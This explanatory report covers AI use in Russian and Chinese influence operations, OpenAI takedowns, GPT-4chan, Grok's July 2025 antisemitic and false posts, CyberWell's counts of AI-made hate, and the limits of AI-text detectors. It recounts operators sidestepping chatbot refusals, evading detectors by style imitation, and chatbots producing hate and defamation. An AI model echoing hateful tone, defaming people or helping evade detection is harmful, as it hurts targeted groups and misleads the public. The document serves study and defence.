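Most of what CopyCop publishes is real news that a model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant, alongside sections on entertainment, lifestyle and technology. A much smaller part consists of fabrications aimed at a particular politician or government, accompanied by forged documents, deepfakes or interviews with supposed whistleblowers. According to Recorded Future, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, probably prepares most of these fabrications, and Dougan some of them.

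Automatically rewritten news makes a site look like a working newspaper. Operators register domains in batches and leave them idle, or let them post this news, until they need one for a fabricated story. Influencers and other Russian networks then spread the story. Of the 35 American-themed sites the operators registered on 29 January 2025, only six had carried an original fabrication or appeared on social media by the time Recorded Future reported on them. The other 29 had only republished news.

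One of the six sites, Capital City Daily, posted a video in which an anonymous member of a Mexican drug cartel claimed that Ukraine was selling American weapons to the cartels. Another story, on two of the sites, accused Zelensky of using American aid to pay journalists for negative coverage of Trump. It relied on a letter that Recorded Future considers almost certainly forged. The effort went into the forgery, the actor and the influencers, and neither story would have been hard to write without AI.

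The number of sites or articles is a poor measure of how much disinformation CopyCop spreads, because most of the articles start from something a real outlet reported, and a fact-checker would find many of them slanted rather than false.

Models write the filler, but a model also worked on at least one of the targeted false stories that people had thought up. In June 2024 Recorded Future judged the targeted stories to be "likely human-crafted". A year later, Silver City News published an "exclusive" about a huge planned Russian attack on Ukraine, which ended with a line of model output saying that the rewrite "aims to provide a clear and concise summary".

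### How far CopyCop reaches

Recorded Future's findings on CopyCop's audience look contradictory. In June 2024 the company reported that the AI-generated articles on the network's new sites had received little or no amplification on social media. In 2025 it wrote that CopyCop's content regularly gets high rates of engagement from real users and has entered mainstream political debate.

The sites in the earlier report were less than a month old, which partly explains the gap between the figures. The bigger reason is that the low figure was for mass-produced filler, while the high one was for targeted fabrications that influencers had promoted. Both figures can be true of one network, and together they suggest that the generated text attracted hardly any readers by itself.

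Recorded Future rates the spread of CopyCop's fabricated stories on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale that the Brookings Institution published for comparing influence operations. A Category One operation stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts. A Category Three operation has reached several communities on several platforms, and a Category Four operation has reached mainstream media. The company generally places CopyCop's stories in Categories Three and Four and says that some have reached Category Five.

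In 2026, The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reported a higher figure, at least 2.3 million views for a single post with an invented story about Maia Sandu, the president of Moldova. That figure is for the most successful post and does not show how many views a typical one gets. The same article cites a Microsoft count of more than 1,000 artificially generated videos that the network used in the first three months of 2026, or over ten a day. Before then, CopyCop's French sites had already started adding their own station logos to fabricated videos, in a style that Recorded Future compares to Operation Overload and Doppelgänger, two other Russian campaigns that imitate news organisations. The most widely viewed content is now largely video, and safeguards on text chatbots have little effect on it.

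The network remained active throughout the year. It targeted the Baltic states in September, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). Hock's *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (2026) reports that it also tried to stir up voters before two German state elections. Shortly before the American midterms, it spread fabricated claims about three Democratic Senate candidates, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). Recorded Future believes that another Russian publisher, the Pravda network, produces more than CopyCop.

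### A think tank with borrowed professors

Fake accounts are harder for outsiders to study than propaganda websites, whose articles are public. A social media company can see who controls an account and how many people read it, while an AI company can see what the operator asked the chatbot for. Each needs the other's information to understand the whole operation. The most complete public information comes from OpenAI's reports on the operations it bans from ChatGPT.

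OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, describes the promotion of the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. People who very likely worked from Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. They wrote their requests in Russian, asked mostly for English, and told the model to remove any sign that the author was Russian.

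The institute's own articles did not come from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. A paper on migration policy, for example, was attributed to an Australian professor of food science. The site claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the site also listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Copied scholarship was evidently more useful to the operators than generated text, because readers who looked it up would find that real academics had written it.

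The site also published an index of national "sovereignty" that was flattering to Russia and critical of Western countries. One article on Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call an alliance of their Social Democrats, Greens and liberals a traffic-light coalition. A machine translator presumably left the word untranslated.

The operation's audience was small. OpenAI gives no total for accounts or posts, but says that typical posts had few views and that the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI mentions no jailbreak, and the operators probably would not have needed one to generate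 a LinkedIn post recommending an article.

### Who posts it matters more than what it says

The best evidence on what gives a generated post an audience comes from an unplanned comparison in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with some 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

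One model wrote all six tweets from the same prompt, so differences in writing quality are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The sample is small, and the accounts differed in more than follower count. Still, it seems unlikely that a more eloquent model could have made up for a difference of 599,000 followers.

OpenAI's other cases from 2026 vary widely in what the operators wanted from ChatGPT and in what they achieved.

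| Operation and likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Known audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish Food" (the Rybar case), Russia | Posts in several languages | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | Top of Three |
| "No Bell", Russia | Articles and posts on African politics | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page, almost none for three others; articles on African news sites | Low Four |
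| "Trolling Stone", several countries | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | A few hundred followers per page; articles in regional Argentine outlets | Low Four |
| "Tech and Tariffs", China | Comments and cartoons against US policy | Little or no engagement | One |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Promotional posts | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
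| "Bogus Bylines", Iran | Articles by invented journalists | Almost 100 published articles, often with few reactions | Four |
| "Dark Clark", Russia | Internal reports | Fact-checks and official denials | Five |

"No Bell" was put in a higher category than Rybar because news sites in Africa printed its articles, even though Rybar's tweets had far more measurable views than anything in "No Bell". Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. Meta, which had tipped off OpenAI about the operation, removed its Facebook pages.

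Getting a human editor to publish an article is an old technique that suits generated text well. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small or medium-sized outlets, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. In both "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone", someone removed the dashes, which people associate with ChatGPT, from an article before it was published. This garbled one article in Ghana.

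OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes two cases, including "Dark Clark", the first operation that OpenAI has placed in Category Five. Generated articles contributed little to Dark Clark's success. The Russian operators apparently controlled a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre's local staff did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

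The group attracted attention with fake audio. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. Johnson takes such denials as a sign that a story has become too big for the authorities to ignore.

### Refusals and ways round them

OpenAI describes no jailbreak in its February, June or August cases. The operators got most of what they wanted by asking, since a comment about electricity prices or an article praising a president looks like ordinary political writing. The same was true of the election requests that Williams and colleagues tested. The people behind "Dark Clark" wrote a report to their boss, which is an even more innocuous task.

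OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of Chinese accounts that asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him, but it did not refuse the group's requests for comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The people behind "Tech and Tariffs" also obtained batches of Chinese-language comments that drew on antisemitic ideas, such as the claim that Jewish money controls public opinion, apparently without using any trick to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

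According to the February report, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI searched for the campaign's results and found very little. No video on the YouTube channel it identified had more than four views, and the campaign's most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, had 108 views. The user's report said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The refusal had not stopped the campaign, but the removals may be a major reason so few people saw it.

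### What the reports miss

The same user's documents described a much larger operation, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on its own machines. OpenAI had no record of what those models wrote, and it learned of their use only because an official asked for help with paperwork.

Developers' reports generally have this weakness because they can draw only on requests that reach the company's own servers. The articles CopyCop has produced since moving to its own servers could not have appeared in any AI company's logs. Operators who use several commercial services are also partly hidden from each company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this practice as increasingly common, and the "No Bell" user used Google's Gemini for images.

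The published cases overrepresent people who rely on American chatbots and are careless enough to get caught, so nobody can calculate from them how much generated propaganda exists or how well it usually works. Operators with the money and skill to run their own models are underrepresented, and they may well be more capable. They aren't always careful, though, since CopyCop runs its own model and still publishes the model's stray remarks.

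OpenAI and Recorded Future also have commercial interests in what they report. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and its June report was about campaigns against the company itself and the data centres it depends on. Recorded Future sells the monitoring that its reports recommend. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and OpenAI's low ratings for most operations hardly exaggerate the threat. Evidence from the operators' own reports needs more caution, because people who describe their work to a client or a superior have an incentive to make it sound effective.

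When operations run their own models, investigators must look for traces outside the model, such as leftover notes, shared servers and leaks. The notes help only while operators are careless, and Recorded Future was already finding fewer of them on CopyCop's sites in June 2024. Shared servers can link hundreds of sites to one another but provide less evidence of who pays for them. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and the *Washington Post* named a suspected GRU officer as the network's paymaster. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, corroborated the officer's links to the network but could not confirm direct involvement, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026).

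In November 2026, hackers published messages, emails and files from Dougan's computers. Hock reports that the data confirm that the think tank funded Dougan's work. They also show that Yuri Khoroshevsky, whom earlier press reports had identified as a member of a GRU unit, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for his fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that the leak includes a simulation of the program Dougan built to distribute disinformation articles in bulk with the help of AI. The journalists received the material from an anonymous source who said it was incomplete. They checked samples against other data, and one person whose email was in the leak confirmed sending it.

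Judging by the messages, the work did not make Dougan rich. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that by 2026 he was broke, at odds with his Russian contacts and furious about Russia's internet censorship, which was interfering with his own connection.

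## Hateful content from chatbots on forums and social media

Propagandists build fake newspapers and invent journalists to make readers believe a story. People who post hate speech seldom do this, because a slur on an anonymous forum doesn't need a plausible author, and someone who shares a joke about the Holocaust isn't trying to convince anyone of a new fact. Machine-generated hate has therefore reached the public by other routes. The two best-known cases were a YouTuber's prank and a company's misconfiguration of its own chatbot, neither of which involved a covert operation.

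### GPT-4chan

4chan is a message board whose users post anonymously. Its "Politically Incorrect" section, /pol/, is notorious for racism, antisemitism and misogyny. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a language model to write like /pol/ users and had it post there.

Kilcher started from GPT-J, a freely available model, and trained it further on a published archive of the board's posts from 2016 to 2019. The archive held more than 134 million posts (Vee, *Automated Trolling*, 2022) in 3.3 million threads (Vice, *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'*, 2022). GPT-J had no refusal training, so he had nothing to jailbreak. Kathryn Cramer, a critic Vee cites, told him he had chosen GPT-J because OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3.

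Kilcher ran nine copies of the bot for 24 hours, and they posted about 15,000 times. By his account, this was more than 10% of all posts on the board that day. Nobody else seems to have counted, but the figure is plausible. The training archive covers about three and a half years and averages roughly 105,000 posts a day. On an average day, the bots would have written one post in eight. After users noticed the bots, Kilcher adjusted them and ran them again. They posted a total of about 30,000 times over a few days.

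The bots' posting rate exposed them more than their wording did. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, many users were confused at first, until the frequency of posts across the board convinced them that a bot was responsible. Together the nine copies posted about ten times a minute. The Next Web reported that they also posted under the flag of Seychelles, an unlikely location for such a frequent poster. Vee adds that users first had to rule out federal agents, whom they constantly suspect of infiltrating the board. Slower bots with a variety of flags might have gone undetected for longer, but they would also have produced a much smaller share of the board's posts.

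Kilcher played down the harm, telling The Verge, a technology news site, that people on /pol/ fully expect both bots and very bad language. He has a point about the regulars, who had gone looking for such posts and could already read around 100,000 a day. Anna Rogers, one of the researchers who objected, replied that people still read the posts, whether a person or a bot writes them, and compared the effect on mental health to passive smoking, which does cumulative damage.

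### The dispute over releasing the model

Kilcher also published the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, along with code for running it on a server. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face restricted and then disabled access. By then others had posted copies elsewhere.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, argued that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. In response, Kilcher asked for one concrete instance of harm the model had caused, or a likely harm that older models could not cause just as well. He also pointed out that he had not released the code for the bots. Having the model did not give anyone a way to post, he said, because most websites require a login and even 4chan had eventually blocked him.

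The Gradient called the demand for an example of harm "borderline absurd" and compared the release to handing out a malware-making kit and noting a few days later that nobody had been hurt yet. It argued that Kilcher had made it easier for people who could program but knew little about AI to build a hate bot, because he had already done the first several steps. He could also have given researchers the model on request, as he did with the bots' conversation logs.

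Kilcher defended the release on scientific grounds, arguing that his model beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient found this unconvincing because all the models compared did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part. On 21 June 2022, Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Liang accepted that there are good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text but thought there were none for this deployment.

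The release matters less than it seemed to at the time, because anyone can now download a far more capable uncensored model. Kilcher's remark about posting is still relevant. Even in 2022, producing the text was easier than posting it, and he could post 15,000 times in a day only because 4chan is unusually open. Posting isn't an obstacle for a chatbot with its own account on a large social network.

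### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. When users tag Grok in a thread on X, it replies publicly in that thread. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the same holiday weekend, xAI added to Grok's system prompt an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot for all its conversations.

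By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a video game. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes many of its other posts. Grok commented "every damn time" on the surname Steinberg, a phrase antisemites use to suggest that Jews are to blame for whatever has gone wrong. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. Asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people, Grok named Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent descriptions of rape.

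The Steinberg post was false as well as hateful. Grok claimed to recognise a woman in a screenshot as an X user who was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and tagged an account by name. NPR found what appears to be the source video on TikTok, dated 2021, four years before the floods, and the tagged account seemed unconnected to the woman.

xAI gave its explanation late that Friday. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. After testing the instructions piece by piece, the company blamed three of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to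 "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its reply, and the third to answer "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they had led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its values and to echo whatever hate speech a thread already contained.

xAI removed the old code, reworked the system around it and published the new system prompt. It had already deleted the "politically incorrect" instruction on the Tuesday, and it announced that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts. A check before publication is the most relevant of these changes, since it can catch a bad reply whatever instruction or user produced it.

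### Why this was not a jailbreak

In the July 2025 case, xAI itself had changed Grok's instructions, and Engadget notes that some of the chatbot's Nazi references were unprompted. Users did take advantage, and Musk partly blamed them, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. But a user who writes a hateful post and gets a hateful reply from a chatbot instructed to match the post's tone has not bypassed any safeguards.

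A bad system prompt affects everyone who talks to the chatbot, whereas a jailbreak works only for the person who types it. But the company can also correct the prompt for everyone at once, which xAI did after 16 hours.

Configuration doesn't explain everything. Wccftech quoted the company as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", but Musk contradicted this on 12 July. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he complained that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the model level. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point to NPR. Models learn from unfiltered web text and do not precisely understand their system prompts, so an instruction to be blunt can bring out material that the prompt's author did not intend.

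The dates don't quite fit xAI's account either. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites a reply from 5 July, two days before the faulty update, in which Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. In May it had engaged in Holocaust denial and brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI put down to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The 7 July update probably explains why Grok became so much worse that night, but it cannot explain where the model learned to answer this way or why it had started earlier.

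### How many posts there were

Nobody has published a full count of Grok's antisemitic posts. The closest figure comes from Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, whom Axios quotes as saying that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new. His figure covers only one phrase, over a period that Axios does not specify, so the total could be much higher. X deleted many of the posts, which makes a later count difficult, but screenshots had already spread across the platform, according to the campaign group Blue Square Alliance.

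*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic collection of 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and early October 2025, a period that includes the July episode. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, mostly as obscene or insulting. It flagged none as attacks on people's identity, which is a reason to be cautious about automatic measures of hate.

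This can't mean that Grok attacked no one for being Jewish. The researchers call their rate a conservative lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them, and they cut back their collection in July. I suspect the classifier missed some too, since a sneer about a surname contains no slur. The 0.09% is best read as the rate at which Grok used foul language in the replies the researchers collected.

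Migliarini and colleagues then read all the flagged replies to see what had prompted them. Most users had either asked Grok to play a character (one wanted a politician's condolences translated in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words) or sworn at it, and Grok swore back. The researchers found no case of Grok complying with a direct request for something dangerous, such as how to build a bomb. Grok therefore tended to copy the tone of a conversation throughout the period, and in July it had instructions to do so.

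### A chatbot that publishes its own answers

Someone who gets a racist paragraph from ChatGPT still has to post it somewhere. Grok's replies on X are public as soon as they are generated, so publishing, the second of the five links, is no longer a separate step. The replies come from the chatbot's official account and appear in threads that people are already reading.

In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter (now X), and users baited it into praising Hitler in less than a day. Microsoft took it down and apologised. Unlike Tay, which was an experiment, Grok is a standard feature of X that people use to settle arguments about elections and wars.

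Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the same merging of steps for sexualised images of real people. Making and sharing one used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining photographs of the victim, generating the image in private, and distributing it elsewhere. On X, the tool is built in, the photographs are often already there, and the request and the result are both public posts.

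The published counts for Grok's images are much larger than anything known about its text. After xAI gave Grok image editing in December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated millions of sexualised images within weeks, some of them of children. The European Commission opened a formal investigation. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March 2026. In an approximately random sample of two million public conversations with Grok, they found about 50,000 in which it had generated an image. About 3% of those contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent.

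Human annotators reduced the 2,643 conversations flagged by the AI model to about 1,500, so relying on the model alone would have overstated the problem by three quarters. Those 1,500 are about 0.07% of all the conversations in the sample. This percentage is more useful for judging how often people use Grok in this way, while the earlier percentage is more useful for judging the image tool.

The text and image episodes differed in both length and size. xAI ended the worst of the July posts within a day, while the images kept appearing throughout the five weeks of the later study. A company can easily notice a sudden burst of posts praising Hitler, but requests to change a woman's clothes in an image come in one at a time. Nearly a quarter of the targets were also private individuals, who are less able to draw attention to what happened.

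### CyberWell's 307 posts

Among the cases that monitoring groups publish, most AI-made hate on social media comes from ordinary users rather than from a platform's own chatbot. The most detailed account is *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) by CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism on the large platforms and reports posts to them. CyberWell collected 307 AI-generated posts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube between January 2025 and February 2026.

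Analysts found candidate posts with keyword searches and AI detection tools, then checked each by hand. To count as antisemitic, a post had to fit the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition or one of two categories CyberWell has added, for posts that deny attacks on Jews or accuse Jews of staging them. To count as AI-generated, a post had to carry a platform's AI label, an AI tool's watermark, visible signs of synthetic imagery, or a caption or other clue from the user.

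Together, the posts had over 30 million views and 2.8 million likes, shares and comments. Platforms had removed 195 of the 307 posts, or 63.5%. The post counts in this table are calculated from CyberWell's percentages.

| Platform | Posts in the sample | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Instagram and Facebook | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
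| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |

The removal rate for X is based on only 25 posts, so two or three more removals would have changed it noticeably. But CyberWell also found low removal rates on X in its much larger 2025 dataset, which makes the low figure more credible. The overall removal rate was 63.5%, compared with 52.5% in the 2025 dataset. CyberWell thinks the rate was higher partly because the AI-generated sample has fewer posts from X and more violent posts, which platforms remove more readily. Platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that glorified or called for violence, but some of the removed posts had already received hundreds of thousands of views or more.

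CyberWell also reports posts to the platforms, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube treat it as a trusted partner. It asked for the removal of one widely copied song, "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv", which celebrates the deaths of Jews in Iranian attacks. Copies of the song make up a significant share of the sample. Posts that no organisation has reported may well stay online longer.

Almost four fifths of the posts were on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. CyberWell doesn't break the posts down into text, images and video, but the AI-generated examples it describes are videos, pictures and songs. They include fake Pixar trailers set in concentration camps and a fake breakfast-television item about how long it would take to bake "6 million pizzas", a code for the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Most of the tools it names, such as OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo and Suno, generate video or music.

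CyberWell's method detects synthetic video more easily than text. A written comment has no watermark or visual errors such as misshapen hands, and few people disclose that ChatGPT wrote it. If a chatbot had produced thousands of antisemitic comments in the same months, CyberWell's analysts probably could not have recognised them. The report is therefore very poor evidence about chatbot-written text, though it is good evidence about synthetic video.

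One of its examples does show how written comments and AI-generated videos can reinforce each other. In January 2025 a Facebook user joked in a comment that Israelis would claim even toilet paper had been "promised" to them 3,000 years ago. In July people began using Veo to turn the same joke into videos in which a Jewish man claims other people's watches and wallets. The phrase then reappeared in written comments, including one that mocked a rabbi killed in the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney that December. People thought of the joke and wrote the comments themselves, and used the software to turn the joke into videos that could go viral.

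### What a sample of hateful posts can show

CyberWell chose posts that were hateful and AI-generated, which is a reasonable way to learn what such posts look like, how they avoid moderation, and what platforms do about them. The views are also real, so they give a minimum for how often people saw this material, though the true number is certainly higher. CyberWell describes an AI-generated audio clip that blamed Israel for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and was used in nearly 60,000 TikTok videos. The first 50 alone had more than 50 million views, and CyberWell included only some of those videos in its sample.

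The sample cannot show how common such posts are, because the 307 could be most of what existed or a tiny part of it. It also cannot be used to calculate what share of antisemitic posts are AI-generated, or what share of AI-generated posts are antisemitic, since either calculation needs a count of posts that CyberWell had no reason to collect.

The posts averaged about 99,000 views each, but this figure is also probably not typical. Posts with many views are easier to find, so an antisemitic video shown to 30 followers is unlikely to be in the sample. One Instagram account published 17 of the posts and received nearly a fifth of all the views.

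All but five of the posts date from June 2025 or later, which CyberWell interprets as a sharp rise. Better video generators or the war between Israel and Iran that month could have caused a rise. But CyberWell's staff also came across "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv" that June and began searching for copies of it, so they may have found more posts because they knew what to look for. CyberWell also found that support for violence is more than twice as common in AI-generated antisemitism as in other antisemitic content. Many copies of a single violent song could account for part of the difference.

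Estimating prevalence requires a sample of posts that were not selected for being hateful. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) comes closer to this. The researchers collected all or nearly all of the Facebook and Telegram posts that matched certain topic keywords, used a language model to classify them, and checked its classifications against about 800 posts that they had labelled with an expert on antisemitism. They could then compare the prevalence of antisemitism on the two platforms, though the rates apply only to posts about those topics.

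### "At scale"

Researchers and campaigners often say that AI now lets people produce hateful content at scale. Ashique KhudaBukhsh, a computer scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told ABC News in August 2025 that there are now systems "that can create antisemitic content by scale", and that bots can spread it across the internet without needing humans to write it. CyberWell's founder, Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, said that what used to take coordination and skill "can now be created instantly and shared at scale", according to Ynet's *Report warns of surge in AI-generated Holocaust denial ahead of Yom HaShoah*.

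These statements correctly describe what is possible. GPT-4chan had already written a tenth of the posts on a busy forum in 2022. But the ABC News headline *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content* (2025) presents the possibility as a current fact, which the evidence in the article doesn't support.

KhudaBukhsh and his colleagues repeatedly asked models to make a statement "more toxic" and found that some of them readily produced antisemitism, including Holocaust denial and calls for ethnic cleansing. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested four leading models for bias against Jews and Israel. Meta objected that the test had made its model choose from ready-made answers, which is not how people use chatbots. Neither experiment examined anything that people had posted online.

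The article's only evidence from social media is the experience of Samantha Ettus, an influencer who advocates for Israel and spends a large part of each day blocking accounts that send antisemitic messages to her followers. ABC News calls these accounts bots but offers no evidence that a language model writes their messages. Simple bots that repeat the same few lines were common long before ChatGPT, so Ettus' description of the abuse, even if entirely accurate, doesn't establish who or what wrote it.

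Montemayor has stronger evidence for her claim, since CyberWell found real posts with real audiences. The posts show that a handful of people with video generators can reach millions, but they are not evidence of mass production. CyberWell found 307 posts in 14 months, many of them copies of one song, which is a small output for a technology that can write a million posts for the price of a meal.

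No published study appears to have estimated what share of online hate is machine-written. The closest studies measure how toxic machine-written Reddit posts are, rather than what share of hateful posts are machine-written. Estimating that share would require a large, unselected body of hateful posts and a reliable way to tell which ones a model wrote.

Researchers can already do the first part. *A Home for Hate*, for example, used GPT-4o to label social media posts and identified 679,584 as antisemitic, although it warns that some of the labels are wrong. Dividing CyberWell's 307 examples by that total would not give AI's share of antisemitic posts, because CyberWell went looking for its examples, while *A Home for Hate* labelled posts in bulk without checking who or what had written them. The second part is harder, since AI-text detectors do badly on short texts and most hateful posts are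 only a sentence or two long.

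## How much of the web is written by machines

An ordinary web page usually has more text for an AI-text detector to analyze than a hateful post does, so researchers can estimate how much of the open web is machine-written. Estimates from four 2026 surveys fall between a tenth and a half, all far below the 90% in the Europol forecast. The estimates differ mainly because the surveys counted different things, but also because detectors make mistakes.

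### How a detector decides

A detector scores a page's text on statistical patterns, without any record of how the page was written. Whoever runs the detector chooses the score at which a page counts as machine-written. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones.

Some detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of text written by humans and by machines. Pangram, a commercial detector with a free version called Open Pangram, works this way. Others rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. Models tend to choose predictable words, so text with low perplexity looks machine-written. Binoculars, a free detector, compares a text's perplexity with a baseline calculated with a second model.

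Human-written text can also be predictable to a language model. In *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a system built on Binoculars classified htmlbible.com as machine-written. The site hosts the Bible, which appears so often in training data that language models can predict it easily.

Text length also affects how well detectors work. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a test in which three commercial detectors did at least reasonably well on medium-length and long texts but were less accurate on texts under 50 words. A free detector, RoBERTa, was often little better than guessing.

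### What detectors miss

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested how well three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) catch AI text that imitates a particular writer. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It showed three leading models five passages by each author and asked each model for a new piece in the same style. For comparison, the models wrote on the same topics from a prompt of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 passages of each kind.

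The detectors missed at most two passages in 297 of the plainly prompted text. They missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

Epoch AI counted verdicts of "mixed" authorship as misses. Counting them as catches would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%. But Epoch AI tested only imitation as a way of disguising text, not paraphrasing tools or editing by hand.

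Surveys are therefore likely to catch most of the machine-written text that careless publishers put online, but less of what careful ones do. Many publishers are careless. For example, He and Govindan found a car-maintenance site where every guide published since ChatGPT's launch began with formatting code that a chatbot had left in. A propagandist who gives a model samples of local writing to copy would be harder to find.

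### Why a flagged share is not a prevalence

Detectors make two kinds of error, and researchers describe them with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly clears. The pages it flags are a mixture of machine-written pages it has caught and human pages it has failed to clear:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

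Solving this for the prevalence gives a formula known as the Rogan-Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the false flags. The denominator is less than one for any imperfect detector, so dividing by it scales the result up to allow for what the detector missed.

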